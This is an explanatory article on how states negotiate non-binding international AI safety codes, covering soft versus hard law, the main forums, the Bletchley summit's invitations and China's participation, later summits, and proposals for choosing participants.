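# How countries negotiate a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety, and who gets invited

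## What a non-binding code is and where one can be negotiated

An international code of conduct on AI safety is a list of practices that governments, companies or both say they will follow when they build, sell or oversee advanced AI systems. Such codes are non-binding, meaning they create no legal duty. A state that breaks one may lose standing with other states but violates no treaty. Since 2023, governments have negotiated voluntary texts on AI safety at a series of AI summits and in older groups such as the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The texts deal mainly with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

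The next attempt will come from Britain, which takes over the yearly presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in December 2026. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the government wants to use the presidency to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing" on AI. The proposed text is provisionally called the Manchester Compact, after the city where G20 leaders will meet in November 2027. Few people yet know what form it would take, according to a Politico analysis relayed by the Greek news site Enikos in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. It could be a declaration, a code, a set of standards or a first step towards a treaty, and governments would be agreeing to something different in each case.

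### Codes, declarations, standards and treaties

Whether a text binds its parties depends on what they intended. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) point out in *The Concept of Legalization* that the working assumption is that a significant agreement between states is binding unless the parties indicate otherwise. Drafters who want a voluntary text therefore have to make that clear. In 1975 the states behind the Helsinki Final Act, a Cold War accord on European security, specified that it could not be registered with the UN as a treaty. In 1992 negotiators put the words "Non-Legally Binding" in the title of their principles on forests.

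Lawyers are still working out the boundary between treaties and voluntary agreements. The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists that clarifies and develops international law, has a project on non-binding agreements led by its rapporteur, Mathias Forteau. Forteau (2025) proposed definitions in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, and Fife (2026) presented five draft conclusions from the Commission's drafting committee on 5 June 2026. The conclusions will not be binding. In remarks published by the Council of Europe, Forteau said the aim is to clarify what states already do, and added that governments may need something more practical to help them tell a treaty from a voluntary agreement.

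Such texts differ in more than legal force. Abbott and colleagues measure an agreement on three scales: obligation (are the parties legally bound?), precision (how clearly does the text define the conduct it requires?) and delegation (does a court, agency or other third party have the authority to interpret and apply it?). An agreement can be high on one scale and low on another. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was a binding treaty, but most of its commitments were general exhortations. Agenda 21, the action plan from the 1992 Rio conference, was far more detailed but had no legal force. Abbott and colleagues rank the G7 low on all three scales, along with spheres of influence and the balance of power.

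A declaration and a code differ mostly in precision. A declaration is a joint statement of views and intentions. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories encourage developers to provide "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. Two days earlier, the G7 had released its Hiroshima code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Crouse (2023) reproduces its eleven points in *G7 Countries Establish Voluntary AI Code of Conduct*. Under the code, developers should publicly report what their systems can do, where they fail and which uses are inappropriate, and should protect against physical intrusion, cyberattack and insiders. An outsider could check at least roughly whether a company does these things, but it would be hard to say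 what would breach the Bletchley sentence.

*Soft Law* (Thuerer, 2009) places codes of conduct among the instruments that are "more than just policy statements but less than law in its strict sense". This category is broad, and a more precise code is not necessarily stricter. Abbott and colleagues point out that an instruction to drive slowly may produce slower traffic than a limit of 55 miles per hour if drivers would have gone at 50 anyway. Similarly, a detailed AI code requires no change from the leading companies if it describes what they already do.

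A technical standard is narrower still. It is a specification, usually from an expert standards body, that a product or process can be tested against. Abbott and colleagues rate technical standards as highly precise but without legal obligation, and note that users of coordination standards have a reason to follow them as long as they expect others to. Codes can rely on standards for detail. The tenth point of the Hiroshima code is to develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them.

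Treaties, unlike voluntary codes, have legal consequences. A government signs a treaty, then ratifies it (obtains approval under its own law, often from parliament), and once the treaty enters into force the state must perform it in good faith, whatever its domestic law provides. Another state that suffers from a breach can claim reparation or take proportionate countermeasures. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, contrasts the voluntary G7 code with the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which creates a legal duty to respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout an AI system's life. Under a voluntary text a state has no legal claim or remedy, but it can still argue that another government has broken its word and respond politically, for instance by criticising that government in public or ending cooperation. Abbott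 and colleagues left open whether this distinction changes much in practice, though they took states' careful wording of their agreements as a sign that governments think it does.

### Why governments choose voluntary texts

Scholars call an agreement "hard law" if it is binding, precise and gives a third party the power to interpret it. An agreement that is weaker on any of these three points is "soft law". *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) reviews what political scientists and lawyers have written about the choice between them, including the work of Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who did most to set out its logic. Soft law takes less time and effort to negotiate, because states bargain hard and at length over words that will bind them. It also avoids the domestic approval procedures that hold up treaties, such as the vote in the US Senate. Governments give up less sovereignty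 in sensitive areas and have room to adjust as the facts become clearer. Some defenders of soft law add that governments will promise more when they need not worry about enforcement.

Governments can easily join or revise a non-binding code, but they can also easily let it drop. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, almost a year after the summit, without an accession treaty. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a May 2026 update to the Hiroshima process's reporting framework, made on the margins of a G7 ministers' meeting. When the G7 leaders met at Évian in France the following month, their texts did not mention the process.

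States that choose a non-binding code over a treaty mainly give up credibility. A state has more to lose by breaking a treaty, which can bring legal sanctions or damage its reputation for keeping its commitments. Where parliaments turn a treaty into domestic law, citizens and companies can use it against their own government. Treaties can also set up bodies that monitor conduct and interpret unclear clauses. Shaffer and Pollack report that states tend to choose binding agreements when the benefits of cooperation are great and the temptation to cheat is strong.

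AI safety meets the conditions for both soft and hard law, so the theory is of limited help in predicting which states will choose. Abbott and Snidal expect soft law where there are many parties, uncertain facts, difficult ratification, charged politics and unevenly spread gains, and frontier AI has all of these. But a developer gains an advantage by skipping expensive tests that its rivals carry out, and states use hard law to deal with that kind of temptation. For now, the choice depends on politics. Researchers at Chatham House, a London think tank, argue that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through an international agreement, and that China cannot accept inspections that would expose confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If they are right, the realistic choice for the next few years is between a voluntary code and no code.

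Scholars have long disagreed about how much soft law matters. Some realists and traditional lawyers regard it as inconsequential, since a state can ignore it as soon as its interests change. Constructivists, who study how states form their interests, reply that repeated discussion and shared norms can change what a government wants. Shaffer and Pollack also cite the legal scholar Kal Raustiala's distinction between compliance, which means only that conduct matches a rule, and effectiveness, which means that the rule caused the conduct. States can therefore comply fully with a voluntary code that has not changed their conduct.

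Soft law can also lead to binding law. The states behind the ozone convention added the precise and binding Montreal Protocol two years later, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights preceded binding covenants. Chatham House points to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is non-binding but sets out how companies can comply with duties they already have under the AI Act. Such a code carries some weight because of the law behind it, but a G20 text would have no such law.

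### The standing forums

Each established forum has its own members and way of making decisions, and a government that takes a proposal to one accepts both.

The **G7** consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It has no charter or permanent staff. New members join only if the existing ones agree, and the leaders approve texts by consensus. The host may invite guests, as France did at Évian with India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt, but guests do not become members. Other countries can support a text later. The ITU counted 49 jurisdictions behind the Hiroshima code in 2025, the same number as in the group of "friends" that Japan launched in May 2024, after the G7 had finished drafting the code.

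The **OECD** (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) has 38 members, most of them wealthy democracies. Its council must agree unanimously to invite a new member, and candidates go through reviews that usually last years. The council adopts recommendations by consensus, and they are not binding. Non-members may also adhere to a recommendation, as six did when the OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019.

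The **G20** brings together 19 countries, the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union. Its members include China, India, Russia, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, none of which is in the G7. Like the G7, it has no charter or permanent secretariat and works by consensus, so any member can hold up a text. The presidency rotates each year, and the country holding it proposes the agenda, chairs the meetings and invites guests.

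All 193 member states of the **United Nations** have a seat in its General Assembly. To join, a state needs a recommendation from the Security Council and then a two-thirds vote of the Assembly. The Assembly can pass resolutions by majority, although its members often adopt them without a vote. Its resolutions on how states should act are recommendations. In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum to seat all 193 states together with companies, researchers and civil society. However, Chatham House warns that the UN's habit of seeking consensus can weaken a text to what its least willing members will accept.

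The **Council of Europe**, which is separate from the European Union, has 46 members and specialises in human rights treaties. Its Committee of Ministers invites new members and can adopt the text of a treaty by a two-thirds majority. Each state then decides whether to ratify it. Only European states can become members, but others may help to negotiate a convention and sign it. The United States, for example, signed the Council's AI convention when it opened for signature in September 2024.

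A stand-alone summit has none of these rules. The host chooses whom to invite and can decide whether the result needs everyone's consent. At Bletchley, 28 countries, including China, and the EU backed Britain's declaration, a list of signatories that a G7 meeting could not have produced. BusinessLIVE's *US, China and scores of governments sign AI safety ‘Bletchley Declaration’* (2023) described the attendance of a Chinese vice-minister as a first for Western efforts on AI safety. The host can also exclude countries. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) reports that Russia was not invited to the 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul because of its invasion of Ukraine.

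### How the forum settles the guest list

Which countries can negotiate a code depends largely on the venue. Singapore does serious work on AI safety, yet it does not belong to the G7, the OECD, the G20 or the Council of Europe. It has a seat by right in the UN, but elsewhere it depends on an invitation or a chance to support a text that others have written. China also belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, and its absence has larger consequences. Tanner and colleagues cite an estimate by the UN's scientific panel on AI that the United States holds roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. A G7 code can cover the United States but leaves out China. The G20 includes both countries, but either can veto a code there.

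In its 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity*, a UN advisory body examined seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN. It found that seven countries were parties to all of them, while 118, most of them in the Global South, were parties to none. The UN's press release, quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, gives these figures out of 193 member states, so the remaining 68 had joined some initiatives but not others.

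Both numbers depend partly on which initiatives the advisory body counted. One of the seven initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so no country outside the G7 could have belonged to all of them. The advisory body also left out the UN's own texts: two General Assembly resolutions from 2024 and the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Many of the 118 countries had therefore accepted some principles on AI, but they had no part in the smaller groups where governments wrote most of the text on frontier safety. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) still gave seven as the number of countries in all the significant global initiatives, more than a year after the count.

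Since then governments have opened more venues, some of them in competition. Tanner and colleagues report that at a June 2026 summit of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement favouring growth in AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed and which would tentatively be based in Shanghai. This fits Shaffer and Pollack's argument that when powerful states disagree, each promotes its position in the forum that suits it best, and may use new soft law to undercut the old. Negotiations over voluntary texts then turn into hard bargaining and lose much of the ease that soft law is supposed to offer.

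Britain's chosen forum, the G20, already has a recent non-binding text on AI. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* describes the Carolina Principles, non-binding guidelines which, according to the US commerce secretary, every G20 member endorsed in September 2026. They favour rules for particular sectors and advise governments against creating new regulatory bodies for AI. The American presidency planned to put them to the leaders for formal adoption in December. A British compact would need the consent of the same members less than a year later. Britain could avoid this by forming a "coalition of the willing", but the compact would then no longer be a text of the whole G20, and Britain would be using the presidency as a platform for a group it had picked itself.

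The table lists the main international AI texts since 2019. Unless it marks them as binding, they are voluntary.

| Date | Text | Forum | States behind it | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | AI Principles | OECD | 42 at adoption | Governments and AI developers and users |
| June 2019 | AI Principles | G20 | 19 and the EU | Governments and AI developers and users |
| Nov 2021 | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | UNESCO | 193 | Mainly governments |
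| Oct 2023 | Hiroshima code of conduct | G7 | 7 and the EU | Organisations developing advanced AI |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Summit, Britain | 28 and the EU | Governments, with an appeal to developers |
| Mar 2024 | Resolution 78/265 | UN General Assembly | 193, without a vote | Mainly governments |
| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Summit, South Korea and Britain | 27 and the EU | Governments |
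| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Same summit | None; 16 companies signed | Companies |
| Sept 2024 | Framework Convention on AI (binding on ratification) | Council of Europe | 9 and the EU on the first day | Governments |
| Sept 2024 | Blueprint for Action on military AI | Summit, South Korea | 63 | Governments |
| Feb 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Summit, France | About 60 | Governments |
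| Feb 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Summit, India | Nearly 90, including organisations | Governments |
| June 2026 | AI Opportunity Partnership statement | Pax Silica summit | 35 | Governments |
| July 2026 | Agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization | Shanghai meeting | 29 | Governments |
| Sept 2026 | Carolina Principles | G20 ministers | All members, according to the US | Governments |

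### The vocabulary of a negotiation

Diplomats use a small set of terms for the steps from invitation to finished text. The *host* is the government that convenes a summit and usually chairs it, so it issues the invitations and the first draft. *Sherpas*, the officials who negotiate on the leaders' behalf, do most of the bargaining before the leaders arrive. The chair circulates a *zero draft*, the first full text for comment. As objections come in, square *brackets* mark the words that delegations have not yet agreed on. When little remains in dispute, the chair may set a *silence procedure*, under which the text counts as agreed unless a party objects before a deadline.

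*Consensus* means that a meeting adopts a text without a vote because no participant formally objects, though some may dislike it. With *endorsement*, each state decides whether to add its own name, and a refusal does not block the others. Palayer and Bruun report that 63 countries endorsed the blueprint from the Seoul summit on military AI, while China, India and Israel attended but declined. A host can also publish a *chair's summary*, an account of the discussion that needs nobody else's approval. Britain issued the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) alongside the declaration agreed there.

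A *like-minded group* is a set of states that meet separately because they already share political views or alliances. *Middle powers*, such as Britain, Canada and Singapore, have diplomatic weight but do not lead frontier AI development. In a *pledge and review* arrangement, each state sets its own target and all of them meet regularly to compare progress, as governments do under the Paris climate agreement.

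## How a host decides which countries to invite

The host of a stand-alone summit decides separately whether to invite each country, which sessions to let it into, and which texts to ask it to sign. Britain invited China to the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. China signed the main declaration but was not among the governments that agreed a plan for testing AI models the next day. New Zealand was on Britain's list of confirmed attendees but did not sign the declaration until eleven months after the summit.

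### What hosts look for

British ministers explained their choice of countries for the Bletchley summit piecemeal, usually when someone challenged a particular choice. They and their critics repeatedly raised five considerations: a country's ability to build advanced AI, balance between regions, alliances, the diplomatic weight a guest brings, and how likely it is to agree to the text.

The ability to build advanced AI is the easiest criterion to defend in public. Used alone, it would produce a very short list, because the United States and China hold about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil and Chile all signed at Bletchley, though none is home to a leading AI developer. A broad list also lets the host say that the signatories represent much of the world. After the summit, the UK government told Parliament that they represented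 a majority of the world's population and economy, as well as the current leaders in AI. The claim about population would have been false without China, which has more than a sixth of the world's people.

The government started with its allies when deciding whom to invite. According to the Financial Times, it initially described the summit as a meeting of "like-minded countries" only. Ministers dropped that description when they invited China, but used it again for part of the second day.

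A prominent guest also makes the host look more important, which gives the guest some leverage. Shortly before the summit, when several G7 leaders seemed likely to stay away, Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) argued that China's attendance would help Britain assert itself in global AI governance. China accepted the invitation but appeared to keep open the option of withdrawing at the last minute, after the United States had tightened its controls on exports of AI chips. The day after the US announced those controls, President Xi Jinping launched an alternative, China's own Global AI Governance Initiative.

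A host wants signatures by the end of the meeting, so it considers how likely each government is to agree. A government that is likely to refuse can spoil the result or force the host to weaken the text to get its signature. Hosts have to guess in advance which governments will sign, and many people guessed wrong about China.

Space also limits how many countries a host can invite. Matt Clifford, one of the summit's organisers, wrote in October 2023 that there would be around 100 attendees, split roughly between ministers, company chiefs, academics and civil society. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported that he attributed the limit to Bletchley Park's small size and the organisers' wish for a tightly focused meeting. About 150 people came. Inviting more countries would have left fewer places for companies and researchers.

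### The dispute over China

Preparations began in early September 2023. According to a paper the UK government (2023) published before the summit, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, opened the formal engagement, and the prime minister's representatives, Jonathan Black and Clifford, started talks with other countries and leading AI companies.

Britain decided to invite China before working out what China would attend. At the UN General Assembly, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the Financial Times that the government was still "working through" exactly how China would take part. He added that he did not think meaningful multilateralism was possible without engaging China.

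Liz Truss, Rishi Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, wrote to him asking him to reconsider inviting China. She argued that Britain should work with its allies and not with "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy". In a passage quoted in a South China Morning Post opinion article, she added that no reasonable person would expect China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit. Other British lawmakers questioned whether China belonged in meetings about sensitive technology.

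Sunak replied in a speech on 26 October that a serious strategy for AI meant "at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers". Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, offered a narrower defence in City A.M.'s *UK minister*, saying the summit would discuss safety but not technical advances, which Britain would share only with its allies.

Truss doubted that China would keep its word, while Sunak argued that an agreement on AI risks would cover too little without China. Both could be right, since they were largely addressing different questions. How much Truss's objection matters depends on what the agreement says. The Bletchley Declaration was so vague that the other signatories gave up nothing by signing alongside China. But if an agreement required countries to share test results or security methods, a dishonest partner could profit from what it learned. Berry's distinction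 between safety and technology therefore works well for a declaration but less well for testing, where evaluators need to know what the most capable models can do.

Experts disagreed about how much Britain's invitation to China achieved. Henshall (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, quoted Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, who thought China's presence was important because it was one of the two main developers of frontier models. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, warned against seeing the summit as a sign of better relations when the United States had just tightened its chip controls for the second time in a year. He added that American diplomats complained that China put its rivalry with Washington ahead of shared problems such as climate and space debris. Robert Trager of the Oxford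 Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, replied by citing the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union both backed while they were on bad terms.

China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, who shared the stage with the American commerce secretary at the opening session. In his speech he defended the open release of AI models and the right of all nations to develop AI, which Drexel took as a reference to the chip controls. China then signed the declaration. Sunak told reporters that some people had opposed inviting China at all, that others had thought it would never agree to a text, and that "both were wrong". He was right about the second group, but China's signature could not settle Truss's objection, which was about what China would do afterwards.

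### What China attended on the second day

Published accounts of China's participation on 2 November contradict one another. The South African broadcaster eNCA reported that Britain had not invited China to the more sensitive discussions, which took place largely behind closed doors. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) reported that Wu attended the "closed-door government leaders' meetings". The South China Morning Post reported that Chinese officials attended on both days but missed one meeting on safety and security risks.

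Official documents resolve most of this, because they show that two sets of meetings ran at the same time on the second day. In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) programme, dated 16 October, Sunak was to convene a small group of governments, companies and experts, while Donelan would "in parallel" reconvene her international counterparts to agree next steps. The organisers had therefore announced the split more than two weeks beforehand, when it was still uncertain whether China would come.

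China's science ministry said on 3 November that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting the previous day, which fits Donelan's meeting. Reuters reported the statement under the headline *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023), which may have helped to spread the confusion. Reuters also quoted the British government's description of those at Sunak's meeting as "a small group of like-minded senior representatives".

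The outcomes of each meeting support the same conclusion. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), participants in one of that day's roundtables, held under Donelan, called on countries to nominate experts to advise on a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. The UK government recorded in its chair's summary that all countries attending welcomed the report, but that only "a number of countries" agreed to the testing plan. China later nominated Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, to the report's advisory panel.

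Sunak's meeting produced the testing plan. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) statement lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States, Britain and the EU, together with ten companies. The list does not include China or any Chinese company, although Alibaba and Tencent were among the summit's confirmed attendees.

Wu was therefore very probably in the ministers' meeting and not in Sunak's, but this is an inference because the roundtable summaries do not list who attended. Dowden chaired a roundtable on international priorities for the next five years, the same subject that The National (2023) had given for the first of Sunak's two sessions, so Sunak's group and the wider group may have overlapped more than the programme suggests.

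Neither government explained the arrangement. A British spokesperson declined to discuss individual countries, and the Chinese ministry referred questions to the British. The day before the meeting, Dowden had told Bloomberg TV that some sessions were for like-minded countries and might not be appropriate for China. Reuters reported speculation that Britain wanted to present a united front. It also noted that a vice-minister was junior to the attendees at Sunak's meeting, who included the American vice-president and the president of the European Commission. The Chinese ministry would not say why China had not backed the testing plan, so it is unclear whether Britain had asked China to back it.

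A simpler explanation is that the plan dealt with national security. Governments would test new models for national security risks before and after release, share the results with other countries where they could do so securely, and work with others that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". China had been invited because of its capabilities, but it was left out of this session because Britain and its allies did not regard its interests as aligned with theirs.

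### Thirty invitations and 28 signatures

Officials and journalists have also given different totals for Bletchley. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page refers to "the 30 nations that were invited" to the summit, while 28 countries and the EU endorsed the declaration.

The panel page has entries for 30 countries, as well as the UN, the OECD and the EU. The countries are the 28 signatories plus Mexico and New Zealand. Britain is one of the 28 and, as host, did not need an invitation. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) list of confirmed attendees, last updated on the eve of the summit, includes New Zealand, so the government expected New Zealand to come, but New Zealand did not sign at the time. Mexico is not on the list. Chile is also missing from it but signed, so the list was not final. Neither document gives a reason why Mexico and New Zealand did not sign.

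*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) gives a third count that is easy to confuse with these. It states that Britain invited "28 participants" to the first day and lists 27 countries and the EU. The list omits Mexico and New Zealand, so apart from Britain's absence, it matches the signatories rather than the invitees. Its total matches the declaration's 28 only by coincidence.

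The table sorts the countries by region. The totals exclude the EU, and the last column lists the members of the group behind the testing plan.

| Region | Invited, with the host | Signed the declaration | Backed the testing plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, with Türkiye | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| United States and Canada | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Latin America | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Africa | 3 | 3 | 0 |
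| Middle East | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **30** | **28** | **10** |

The ten countries in the last column are the G7 plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea. Britain gathered a fairly varied group for the declaration, but it took the more practical step with these ten.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit together in May 2024 and kept the two levels. The leaders met by video. The same ten countries and the EU that backed the testing plan also backed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The wider group met at ministerial level, and Velasco and colleagues say it had the same 28 participants as Bletchley. That can only be roughly right, given how they counted the first time. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement, one country fewer than signed the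 Bletchley Declaration, so at least one government that signed in 2023 did not sign again.

When the next summit is six months away, reusing the last guest list lets the hosts avoid reopening an argument like the one over China, and the guests already know the previous text. But it also makes the first host's choices the starting point for later hosts.

The French organisers of the February 2025 summit expected more than 90 countries, about three times as many as Britain had invited. They also set up working groups that met beforehand and held affiliated events for people outside government, on subjects including the future of work and culture. About 60 countries signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain did not. India's summit in New Delhi a year later was also large, and nearly 90 countries and organisations endorsed its declaration. These totals do not measure attendance,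 because a government can attend without signing or, like New Zealand, sign long afterwards.

Hosts that invited more countries also set broader agendas, and it is hard to tell which decision caused the other. A host that wants to discuss jobs, languages or public services has good reason to invite countries without frontier developers, but a host that has already invited 90 countries also needs subjects that matter to all of them.

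### Who was missing and what the hosts answered

Bletchley had no guests from North Africa, Central Asia, the Caribbean or the Pacific island states. Only three African countries attended, and South Africa was not among them. Russia was also absent. No leaders came from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia. India, which held the G20 presidency at the time, and Brazil, which succeeded it a month later, were represented only at ministerial level.

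China attended the summit and made one of the complaints itself. According to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), its delegation called for developing countries to have more representation in AI governance. China has its own reasons to argue this, since it wants those countries to support its rival initiative, but the complaint can be judged apart from China's motives. A speaker at a later meeting transcribed by the United Nations explained that absence matters because the countries and companies with the most computing power also have more say over which risks researchers measure, which tests they accept and which languages they examine. A country left out of the discussion may find that nobody has tested a model in the language its people speak.

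The speaker said that 118 countries had no meaningful involvement in the main discussions, and attributed the figure to a preliminary scientific assessment. The UN advisory body counted the same number in 2024, before the Paris and New Delhi summits. If the figure repeats that earlier count, it cannot show whether the larger summits helped.

Britain replied in its chair's summary that many participants agreed frontier risks required countries to "look beyond traditional groupings" and work with those whose views and interests differed. Before the summit, organisations such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute had hosted discussions with a broader group. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others also announced £80 million for AI projects in Africa. The governments behind the testing plan promised to look for ways to help developing countries build their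 own safety-testing capacity.

The hosts offered developing countries consultation, money and technical help, but not a place among the leaders, and the leaders' group kept the same members in Seoul. France and India responded to the complaint by opening the wider part of the summit to many more countries.

### Four ways to choose participants

Hosts have so far improvised when choosing whom to invite. The memo by Velasco and colleagues describes four ways to choose participants and gives the case for and against each. Its authors include researchers from Chinese institutes and Google DeepMind, and they drew on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits. They state that authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation.

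**Host-driven selection** is the current system. It is quick and lets the host fit the list to its agenda, but the participants can change every year, and countries left out may suspect favouritism. At Bletchley, Sunak could invite China over the objections of his own party without asking any other government's permission, but he had no published rule to point to when critics asked why. One proposal is for the previous, current and next hosts to draw up the list together, as a troika, which would give the next organisers six months to a year to prepare.

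**Curated membership** means a fixed group that countries join by meeting agreed criteria. The authors expect more continuity, more focused discussion and perhaps stronger commitments, and countries outside the group would know how to qualify. But a few powerful states might dominate, and the members would have to agree on criteria that others accept as fair. This is difficult because every criterion favours some countries. Counting the companies that build frontier models would favour the United States and China, giving weight to regulation would favour the EU, and giving weight to researchers would favour Canada and Britain.

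A **blended model** combines a permanent core of countries with guests the host chooses, much as the G7 invites India or Kenya for a year. The core provides continuity and the guests bring in other views, but the two groups may come into conflict, particularly if guests have to approve a text the core has already settled.

**Universal participation** would open the summit to every country, perhaps with arrangements to give each region a voice. It has the strongest claim to legitimacy, in the sense that others would broadly recognise the forum as fair, representative and entitled to decide. But decisions would be difficult, the agenda could become too broad and the outcome might be weak.

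Velasco and colleagues recommend two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI and have a limited membership, with leading AI companies possibly attending as observers. Track 2 would discuss public benefits and wider effects on society with a larger group of countries. The criteria for Track 1 could include a country's AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, concentration of experts and regulation. Members would review these criteria periodically. Velasco and colleagues name 16 potential members: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States.

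This is close to a formal version of what Britain did at Bletchley. The list includes all eleven members of the leaders' group and, more importantly, adds China and India. The paper warned that a series that relied heavily on the international network of AI safety institutes, to which China did not belong, might discourage China from taking part.

The proposal has weaknesses. Its list includes no African or Latin American country, even though it aims to bring Global South perspectives into the series. The two tracks would also differ in power, not only in subject. Track 1 members would set the agenda on advanced AI, choose hosts from among themselves and help decide who joined Track 2. The proposal also recommends that governments concentrate their political declarations on Track 1. A country in Track 2 would therefore have little influence over rules for systems that its citizens use. Someone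 would also have to choose the first members before there were any to agree on the criteria.

The reasons for keeping China out of Sunak's meeting in 2023 would still apply if it were admitted to Track 1. Governments that want to compare security tests of unreleased models would probably still do so in a smaller group. A formal core might then handle declarations while the most sensitive work happened elsewhere, as at Bletchley.

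Hosts have not taken up the idea. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues returned to the subject in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (July 2026), after the Paris and New Delhi summits. They found that the series had grown and had announced hosts as far ahead as 2028, but still relied on informal arrangements, with the host setting the agenda and an improvised secretariat. They renewed their case for two tracks and argued that wider public engagement should not displace sustained work on frontier AI. In 2025 they had feared that summits might lose political attention as rival forums multiplied. Their newer concern was that a large and popular summit could neglect the subject Britain had started the series to address.

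### What Britain can still choose in the G20

The G20 comes close to the blended model, since it has fixed members and the host can add guests. Britain would ordinarily have to work there with the African Union and with three countries that were not among its 30 in 2023: Argentina, Russia and South Africa. It could bring in Singapore, the only country from the Bletchley leaders' group outside the G20, as a guest.

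Members also expect each other's leaders to attend. Velasco and colleagues point to the G20 as a model for this, because some countries have sent heads of government to the AI summits and others have sent junior officials. Wu's rank was a possible protocol reason for leaving him out of the leaders' meeting at Bletchley. That reason would not apply if China sent its president or premier to Manchester.

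Britain would keep more control over the other two decisions. It could hold smaller meetings on testing or security alongside the main summit and ask only some members to sign a more demanding text. Members left out of those meetings could still object to the statement that all the leaders have to approve, a form of pressure nobody had over the host at Bletchley.

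## Whether a small group or a large one gets a better agreement

A host that asks only some countries to sign a text usually hopes to make it more demanding. Political scientists describe this as a trade-off between breadth, meaning how many states join an agreement, and depth, meaning how much it changes what they do. When all members must accept the same rules, a reluctant state weakens them for everyone. The others can agree on stricter rules without that state, but it then carries on as before.

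### Depth and the reluctant member

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) measures the depth of an agreement by how much it changes states' behaviour compared with having no agreement. By this measure, a detailed AI code is shallow if it mostly describes existing practice.

Downs and colleagues were answering scholars who had found that states usually keep their treaties without much enforcement and concluded that enforcement matters little. They suspected that states mostly sign treaties that require little of them. They compared this to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsal time but still makes few mistakes because it now plays easier pieces.

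Downs and colleagues modelled two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by cheating while the other keeps its word. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the shared benefit, so a deeper treaty needs a heavier punishment, in this case a longer return to high tariffs. In their model, the threat of two periods of high tariffs can sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even the threat of permanent high tariffs cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. A voluntary AI code usually has no agreed punishment. If they are right, governments will keep to a demanding code only when they expect that breaking it would damage their reputation or lead others to stop cooperating with them.

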